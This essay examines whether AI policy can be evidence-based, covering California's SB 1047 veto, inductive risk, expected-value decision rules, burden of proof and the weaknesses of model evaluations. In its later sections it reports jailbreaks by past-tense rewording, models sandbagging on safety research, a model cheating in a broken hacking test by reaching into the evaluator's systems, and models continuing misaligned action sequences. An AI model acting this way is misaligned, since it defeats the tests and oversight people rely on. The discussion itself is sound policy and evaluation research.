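# Can AI policy be evidence-based while the science of evaluating and interpreting AI models is immature?

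## What evidence-based AI policy means and why it is disputed

Evidence-based AI policy is the idea that governments should base their rules for artificial intelligence on scientific findings about what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. Few people oppose this broad principle, but its supporters disagree about how to apply it because the evidence is limited. The tests that companies and governments run on AI models are new, as are the methods for studying how the models work inside, and they often don't give clear answers to the questions lawmakers need to settle. The disagreement became political in 2024, over a bill in California.

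### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and both houses passed in late August, applied to very large models, those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other comparably grave harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill addressed marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools such as search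 engines already make possible.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the size thresholds.

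Most of these duties were process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as duties to test, document and report. But one clause was substantive regulation, a rule on what developers may do with their systems. It barred them from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. That clause relied heavily on the testing, and the bill had no provision for inconclusive test results.

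Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wrote that any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not settle for one that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase the message does not define. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce such an analysis of the most advanced models, their capabilities and their risks.

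Newsom's specific objections were that the bill picked out models by cost and computing power, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. These objections are reasonable, but they are about which models a law should cover, and new studies on AI and bioweapons would not have answered them. Newsom also did not say what finding would have been enough. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks".

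Wiener disagreed in a press release on his California State Senate site, calling it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since some of the world's leading AI experts had helped to craft it. He was appealing to expertise more than to data. Both sides claimed that the evidence supported them, but neither had said what would count as evidence or how much of it a law like this one needed.

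### What the term means elsewhere

Other fields have had longer to decide what counts as evidence, and they have not all reached the same answer. In health policy, evidence usually means the results of randomised controlled trials or, failing those, observational data. A trial assigns patients at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so that researchers can attribute a difference in survival or recovery to the treatment. Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for faults such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it for observational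 evidence if, for instance, the effect is very large.

Under GRADE, a panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation. The two usually go together, but a panel may firmly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, the illness is likely to kill the patient and the treatment is unlikely to do much harm. This matters for AI because it shows that even in medicine, weak evidence does not automatically mean inaction.

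Economic policy has a looser standard for what counts as evidence. A central bank cannot randomly assign countries to high or low interest rates, so it relies on forecasts, which combine past data with a theory of how households and firms behave. Economists treat both the data and the theory as evidence. American law is broader still. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which President Trump signed in 2019 with bipartisan support, requires federal agencies to draw up plans for building evidence, to share data that are not sensitive, and to appoint an official to oversee programme evaluation. The Act does not specify how much evidence agencies must have before they act.

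What counts as evidence in AI policy depends heavily on which of these traditions it borrows from. A forecast that some future model will help a novice build a weapon would be very weak evidence by the standards of a drug trial, but a central bank might give it some weight if the reasoning were explicit and the data sound. Newsom's "trajectory analysis" sounds much more like the economist's kind of evidence than the physician's, although the phrase "empirical evidence and science" suggests laboratory research.

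AI policy has no established equivalent of GRADE. The closest thing to a common review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a survey that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They assess the science but do not recommend policies.

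### The instruments

Much of the evidence available to reviewers comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. A simple capability test measures how many known security flaws a model can find in a piece of software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77 percent of them. To test a behavioural tendency, an evaluator might simulate users who state a false belief about their health, and measure how often the model agrees with them in order to please them. To test a safeguard, an evaluator tries to make the model answer a request it ought to refuse, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

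Interpretability is research into which of a model's internal computations cause its behaviour. An evaluation records only the behaviour itself.

Evaluating and interpreting AI models are both young sciences of measurement. One sign of this is that they lack agreed instruments. Bengio and colleagues call research into suitable metrics for AI "immature and fragmented". Test designers often use ad hoc procedures, data that outsiders cannot inspect, and scores that nobody has validated. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly through shortcuts that would not help in real work. Such a test has poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the property it is said to measure. Interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

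Replication, in which a second laboratory repeats the first one's experiment, is also scarcer than in settled fields. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so independent researchers cannot build their own copy to check a developer's account. Companies also keep more capable systems in-house than the ones they let the public use. Even when outsiders have access, results can be hard to reproduce. The findings of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

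For policy, the most serious weakness is the link from measurement to outcome. A doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure can draw on decades of data about how that affects the risk of a stroke, but nobody has comparable data connecting a model's test score to the harm it later causes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch the "evaluation gap". It also affects estimates of usefulness, since good scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

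Companies and governments already base decisions about releasing models partly on these tests. In other industries where failure can kill people, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical threshold for reliability, but AI developers cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind. By the summer of 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, still described evaluation methods as "underdeveloped" and the institutions that might carry out independent assessments as "embryonic".

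### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. But "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" to potentially serious effects.

The report traces the dilemma to two causes. One is the scientific gap just described. The other is that developers know things about their models that governments do not, including what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the models performed on internal tests. More research might eventually close the first gap, but a disclosure law could narrow the second fairly soon because developers already have the information.

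The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's role in finding software vulnerabilities. They have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. Newsom's decisions in September 2024 roughly match this division, since he signed the bills about present harms and vetoed the one about catastrophes that had not happened.

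The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term to mean that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but may get it only after the moment for deciding has passed. This definition leaves out the risk of acting too soon, which is half of the dilemma in the Safety Report. The agreement between the two documents does not mean much, because Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so they are hardly independent. Neither document specifies which mistake is worse, so readers can take the dilemma as a reason to act if they think bad laws are easy to repeal and catastrophes are hard to reverse, or as a reason to wait if they expect bad laws to last.

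### Three questions in one

The argument over SB 1047 made no progress, partly because participants conflated three questions: whether evidence should inform AI policy, how much evidence a given measure needs, and what to do when evidence is missing.

Hardly anyone disputes that evidence should inform policy. Even Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who are among the sharpest critics of the slogan "evidence-based AI policy", call evidence indispensable in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They head one of their opening passages with a mock declaration that they oppose evidence-based policy, then point out how awful it sounds. As the joke shows, the label makes it awkward to object to a particular demand for proof without seeming to object to science.

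The disagreement starts with the evidence standard, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a government takes a given action. Several members of Congress had opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote and criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take a more qualified position. They argue that if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the underlying risks should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard is self-defeating when it delays transparency rules, because those rules would have supplied some of the missing information. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns measures that commit a government heavily and the second concerns measures that help it gather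 information. SB 1047 contained both kinds, a ban on releasing dangerous models and duties to test and report, so a single judgement about whether the bill was evidence-based could not adequately cover both.

When the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether those who say a system is dangerous or those who say it is safe lose the argument. An article in the newsletter Transformer, written soon after the veto, conceded that nobody had yet seen an AI system help an amateur to design a bioweapon, and added that ideally nobody ever would. The most direct evidence for risks of this kind would be the disaster itself, so a government that insists on such evidence has in effect decided not to prevent the first disaster. The article suggested that people who call for evidence-based rules should name in advance the findings that would change their minds, and that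 those who refuse may simply want no rules. This seems a fair test, but it is harder to pass than it sounds, because naming a finding is of little use if no test can reliably detect it.

Newsom named no such finding in his veto message. In practice, the veto still left the burden of proof on those who wanted regulation, at least for a time. Developers stayed free of the bill's duties, and California had no law of its own on catastrophic risk from the largest models until Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later.

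## How much evidence a policy decision should require

Newsom asked for empirical evidence without saying how much would be enough. No single amount suits every decision. People install smoke alarms without any sign that their house will burn down, but most would want a lot of evidence before agreeing to surgery. In the 1950s, philosophers of science worked out why this is reasonable, in a debate about scientists rather than governments.

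### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Part of a scientist's job, he wrote, is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement. We should want to be much surer before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

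Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to laboratory studies of toxic pollutants called dioxins. Researchers dose rats for two years and compare their cancer rates with those of undosed rats. If the researchers blame dioxin for cancers it did not cause (a false positive), regulators will probably be too strict, which costs industry money. If they miss cancers it did cause (a false negative), regulators will probably be too lax, which harms public health. In any given experiment, a stricter test of statistical significance makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but even a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. And with 50 rats at each dose, researchers cannot detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, although an increase of that size would matter a great deal in a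 population of millions.

The obvious objection is that this lets values into science. Many scientists and philosophers have held that science should be value-free. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) explains that under this ideal, non-scientific values may influence the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. If a toxicologist's politics can affect which findings she accepts, they may also affect what she tells a government that asks her for the facts.

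To prevent this, Jeffrey (1956) proposed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who use the result decide whether that is probable enough. Suppose that tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be probable enough for a vet inoculating monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. The scientist should therefore give them both the probability, because a single decision to accept or reject the batch would not suit them both.

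Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 95 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 95 percent, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal. One is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

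Douglas's more practical answer is that researchers make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same liver slides from an influential study of rats given dioxin, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts could not agree how to classify the slides and settled the matter by majority vote. A pathologist who tends to call borderline growths harmless rather than cancerous will make dioxin look safer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have helped much, because most of the borderline cases came from heavily dosed rats, whose livers showed other damage that would have revealed the high dose. Assumptions also affect regulation. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the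 United States.

She replies to the worry about bias that values should have only an indirect role. They can help settle how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. Some defenders of the value-free ideal point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to state their uncertainty explicitly. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* counters that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Most specialists now reject the ideal, although Brown notes that the consensus is not complete.

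Governments don't need to decide whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Both agreed that whoever acts on a hypothesis must weigh the consequences of being wrong, and they disagreed only about whether scientists should do any of this weighing. A sensible government would ask its advisers for probabilities where they can give them, and for an explanation of how they treated borderline cases. In tests of AI models, one such case is an answer that would give an attacker only partial help.

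### A rule for deciding

Jeffrey advises people who use probabilities to choose the action with the best expected value, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by how likely it is. To apply this to regulation, let *p* be the probability, on present evidence, that some harm will happen if the government does nothing, and *H* the size of the harm in dollars. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a proposed law would prevent, and *C* the cost of the law, including any benefits society would give up.

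Without the law, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With it, society pays *C* for certain and still faces the part of the harm that the law fails to avert, so the expected loss is *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. The second figure is smaller than the first, and the government should act, when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a law would cost $1 billion (*C*) and avert a fifth (*r* = 0.2) of a possible $100 billion harm (*H*). If the harm were certain, the law would save $20 billion, so it is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 5 percent.

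This is Rudner's point in numbers. If the government passes the law and the harm was never going to happen, it has wasted $1 billion. If it does nothing and the harm happens, it has missed a net saving of $19 billion. Since the second mistake is 19 times as costly as the first, the government should be willing to make the first one up to 19 times as often. At a probability of exactly 5 percent it would do so, since the law would turn out to be unnecessary in 95 cases out of 100. A legislator who wanted proof that the harm was more likely than not would be setting the bar ten times too high. (The 5 percent here has nothing to do with the 5 percent level of statistical significance that many researchers use, which limits how often a test will find an effect where there is none.)

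Whether there is enough evidence to regulate AI depends on the regulation. Suppose that, instead of the law, the government considers requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents. This would cost only $10 million and would avert 1 percent of the harm by warning others in time. If the harm were certain, the requirement would save $1 billion, so it is worth having if the probability of harm is above 1 percent. It averts a twentieth as much harm as the law but costs a hundredth as much, so evidence that puts the risk at 3 percent would justify the reporting requirement but not the law.

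A low cost does not justify a measure that prevents no harm, such as a duty to file reports that nobody reads, however likely the harm is. The rule shows only whether a measure is better than nothing, not which measure is best. At a probability of 10 percent, the law and the reporting duty both satisfy the rule, but the law has an expected net benefit of $1 billion and the duty only $90 million.

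The calculation puts deaths and dollars on one scale, which many people dislike. It also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. However, Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average. A government that shared this attitude to catastrophes would pass the law at some probability below 5 percent.

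### What better evidence is worth

Suppose now that the best estimate of the chance of harm in the invented case is 4 percent. The expected loss is $4 billion from waiting and $4.2 billion from passing the law, so a government that had to choose at once should wait. But suppose it could first find out for certain whether the harm was coming. It would then pass the law only if the harm was coming, and would lose $81 billion in that case (the law's $1 billion cost plus the $80 billion of harm it does not avert) and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss would be 4 percent of $81 billion, or $3.24 billion, which is $0.76 billion less than the expected loss from waiting. The government should therefore be willing to spend up to $0.76 billion on finding out, less any harm done during the delay.

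The same calculation at other probabilities, in billions of dollars, gives these results:

| Probability of harm | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from passing the law | Expected loss with perfect knowledge | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 0.90 |
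| 50% | 50.00 | 41.00 | 40.50 | 0.50 |

Knowledge is most useful when the probability of the harm is 5 percent, because that is where the government is least sure what to do. It is of little use when the harm is so unlikely that the government would almost certainly be right to wait.

No real test gives perfect knowledge. A good test might raise the alarm in 80 percent of the cases where the harm is coming and in 10 percent of the cases where it is not. If the initial probability of harm is 4 percent, an alarm raises it to 25 percent, and the government should pass the law. Such a test is worth about $0.51 billion. A worse test might raise the alarm in 50 percent of the dangerous cases and in 40 percent of the safe ones. An alarm from this test raises the probability only to 4.95 percent, so the government should still wait, as it should if there is no alarm. This test is therefore worth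 nothing for this decision, even though it carries some information. A government should check that some possible result would change its decision before it delays a rule to collect more evidence.

A study is worth less if harm occurs while the government waits for it. Suppose the perfect study takes so long that half of the harm the law could have averted happens before the results arrive. At a probability of 4 percent, the study is still worth having, but its value falls from $0.76 billion to $0.36 billion. At 10 percent, the government would do better to pass the law at once, because the expected loss is $9 billion, compared with $9.1 billion if it waits for the study and then acts on it. The government could also pass the law and commission the study anyway. This is attractive if it can repeal the law easily and recover some of the cost, but less so if bad laws tend to last.

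### When the probability is unknown

All of this assumes that someone can estimate *p*. Experts often disagree widely about it for new technologies, and critics doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning a probability to a hypothesis, but added that this does not make the probability zero. People who call a risk "speculative" and then ignore it are in effect treating its probability as zero.

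A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide on a policy. If every expert in the invented case puts the probability between 10 and 50 percent, they disagree a great deal but should all support the law, because even the lowest estimate is above the 5 percent bar. If their estimates run from 1 to 20 percent, the bar falls within the range and the rule doesn't settle whether to pass the law. Averaging the estimates would give an answer, but it would depend on which experts the government asked and how much weight it gave each.

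Sunstein describes a real case of this kind from 2001, when the US government was considering cutting the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year, and it might save as few as five lives annually or more than 100. That is about $40 million per life at one end of the range and $2 million at the other. Reasonable people could look at the same science and disagree about whether to lower the limit.

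One way to decide without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the maximin rule. In the invented case, waiting could lose at most $100 billion and passing the law at most $81 billion, so the rule selects the law, and would do so even if the chance of the harm were one in a billion. Jeffrey called maximin (in a version that statisticians know as minimax) a counsel of extreme pessimism, because a person who follows it acts as if nature were a hostile player choosing the worst possible world. He thought such caution might sometimes be right, but that nobody had explained when.

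According to Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin when nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative may end in catastrophe. Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution under these conditions, so they give no guidance on harder decisions. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. It also favours the law in the invented case. But if the law cost $15 billion instead of $1 billion, the two rules would conflict. Maximin would still favour the law, since its worst outcome is a loss of $95 billion rather than $100 billion. Minimax regret would favour waiting, because the law might waste $15 billion, while waiting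 could miss a net saving of only $5 billion.

Environmental law has mostly used a different approach, the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, contains a strong version. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even where nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

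Sunstein accepts the weak version, calling it a truism but a useful one against interest groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm. He suggests that governments match the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence supports only more research, somewhat stronger evidence supports public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports controls. Under this approach, less burdensome measures require less evidence.

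Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating any possible threat to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it forbids every option, because regulating creates risks and so does doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal, and substitutes for asbestos may themselves cause cancer. Even the limit on arsenic in drinking water might do harm, if it made local water systems so expensive that people dug private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and forget the others.

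Its defenders have offered several replies, most of which Steel, himself a defender, finds inadequate. Some would apply the principle only to risks that meet a minimum standard of evidence. Hopster reports that scholars of the principle seem to agree at least that the threat must be a realistic possibility. This excludes far-fetched risks, but the contradiction returns when a precaution's side effects meet the same standard. Others would consider only the danger that prompted the decision, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection could ignore the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious side effect, and this seems right, since ignoring such effects is what Sunstein objects to. A further reply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government that passes a regulation is acting,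 so the stronger duty would count against the regulation.

Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the risk. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides this into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it because of its side effects. Efficiency means preferring the consistent precaution that does the least damage. Proportionality answers the charge of paralysis, but it requires a government to examine the costs of every precaution, which is most of what Sunstein wanted. The rule *p* × *r* × *H* > *C* also requires this if *C* includes the side effects. If an AI law would delay a useful medical tool, for example, the law's cost includes the harm to patients who go without it.

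### Burden of proof

The law can settle in advance who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, usually with controlled clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the company can't sell it. A company that makes ladders can sell them without such permission. If a ladder collapses, the injured customer normally has to show in court that a defect probably caused the injury, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

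The question of who bears the burden of proof is separate from how much evidence they must provide. Sunstein points out that the effect of assigning the burden depends on what that party must show. A legislature could require AI developers to prove that their models are safe but accept fairly modest proof, or it could require regulators to prove danger with near-certainty.

A strict approval system protects people from badly tested drugs, but sick people may die while they wait for good ones, a problem called the drug lag. Product liability lets new products reach the public quickly, but it compensates victims only after an injury. It works best when the victim can trace the cause and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster.

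Another argument for putting the burden on developers is that they are usually best placed to produce the evidence. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who favours shifting the burden for this reason but warns that it can lead to overregulation. The argument is fairly strong for AI because developers already know a good deal about their models that governments do not. But drug regulation depends on randomised trials, which can show that a drug is acceptably safe for its purpose. If no test can show this for an AI model, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Requiring proof of danger before restricting a model has the opposite effect if no test can show danger, because the model will always be permitted.

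SB 1047 was closer to the law on ladders. The Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce its ban on releasing dangerous models, so a developer whose tests were inconclusive could probably have released its model. If the bill had instead barred release unless the developer had shown that the risk was reasonable, a developer with the same test results could not have released it.

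## What a model evaluation can and cannot show

SB 1047 would have relied heavily on developers' tests, as would a law requiring developers to prove their models safe. Under either law, someone would have to infer harm from a test score. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the exercises in a hacking test. A regulator may infer that the model can break into computer networks, that criminals will use it to do so, and that hospitals and power companies will suffer. Any of these inferences can be wrong. The model may have seen the exercises in its training data, criminals may already have tools that work as well, and the hospitals may have good defences. A low score can also mislead if the test was too narrow or the evaluator didn't try very hard to make the model succeed.

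### From score to ability

A test score is evidence of an ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures that ability. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) show that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65 percent. In ratings they acknowledge are subjective, they treat a high score as good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider it weaker evidence of specialised scientific knowledge in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They consider it hardly any evidence of a general ability to reason, although some developers have used it that way. A regulator therefore has to decide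 which claim a rule depends on before asking whether a test is good enough.

In the largest review of test quality, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Twenty-nine experts then examined how each benchmark worked. Most papers (78 percent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 percent relied partly on tasks that happened to be available, which can skew a test in ways its users don't notice. For instance, one mathematics exam that developers reuse as a benchmark forbids calculators, so its questions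 use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a gap of a few points between two models is real or due to chance. About half (53 percent) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

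These percentages are fairly uncertain. When two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers published academic benchmarks, while companies and governments often use private tests for the most dangerous abilities. Those tests may be better, but outsiders can rarely check whether they are.

Another way to examine tests is to compare their results, since two tests of the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a broad concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately. But if a law required "a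 bias test" without naming one, a developer could pick whichever test favoured its model.

BBQ-accuracy, a popular bias measure, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than the other bias benchmarks did. A model might therefore score higher by getting better at reasoning while staying just as biased. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model.

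Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and tests of them have more parts that can go wrong. In many of these tests, one AI model plays a customer and another grades the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. On one of the benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. This can happen when a benchmark checks only the final state of a database and the right outcome is to leave it unchanged. In another study Caban cites, replacing the model that played the customer changed the agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

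Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30 percent of its validity through bad tasks, 20 percent through unrealistic customers and 25 percent through poor grading, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Caban calls this a heuristic, which seems right, because errors at different stages can also cancel out. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. However, Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold across the field. The agent that did nothing is more convincing evidence, because readers can see that it should have failed without relying on a theory of measurement.

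A valid test can stop working if its questions leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then repeat memorized answers that it could not have worked out. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data of its model GPT-4 (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*). Contamination in a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests but still answer similar ones.

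### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability. The evaluator might write better prompts, give the model a web browser or a place to run code, switch off its safeguards, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try again. Repeated attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a system on each independent try. An evaluator who lets it try once will almost certainly record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once.

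An evaluation that fails to find an ability shows only that the model can do at least as much as it did in the test. This is a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of the model. To establish an upper bound, the evaluator would have to show that no prompt, tool or further training could do better, and nobody can try them all. A careful evaluator can still gather evidence against a hidden ability by putting in more effort than a likely attacker would and by testing easier parts of the task. For example, a model that can't find an obvious flaw in a short program probably can't break into a well-defended network.

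This reasoning assumes that the model is not deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call "sandbagging". If it is, a better prompt may not help. In January 2026 the law firm CMS reported in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* that the UK AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. By November, OpenAI had reported covert underperformance by its model GPT-6 Astra on safety research tasks, as N8 Programs (2026) notes in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*.

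Sometimes the test itself is faulty. UK AISI set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve, so a score of zero would not have measured the model's ability. The mistake was hard to overlook because the model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

### From ability to use and harm

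An evaluator tests a model with particular tools, instructions and spending limits, which may differ from those the public uses. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results for these two Anthropic models depended on large computing budgets or on configurations that customers cannot get. Such results may overstate what an ordinary user can do with the model. Test results can also understate what users can do if the developer later gives the model a new tool or a customer connects it to a company's internal systems.

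The situation a model is tested in can also change the result. When UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, it found no case of a model doing so spontaneously. The few apparent cases were mistakes by the AI judge. But when the institute placed models partway through a series of misaligned actions, they sometimes continued. The first result alone would give a regulator too favourable a view of the models. A regulator who saw only the second might not know that the test had supplied the earlier misaligned actions.

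The last step, from use to harm, depends mostly on factors outside the model: whether anyone wants to misuse it, what they could do without it, and who would stop them. Testing the model alone provides no information about these factors. Uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, can provide some of this information.

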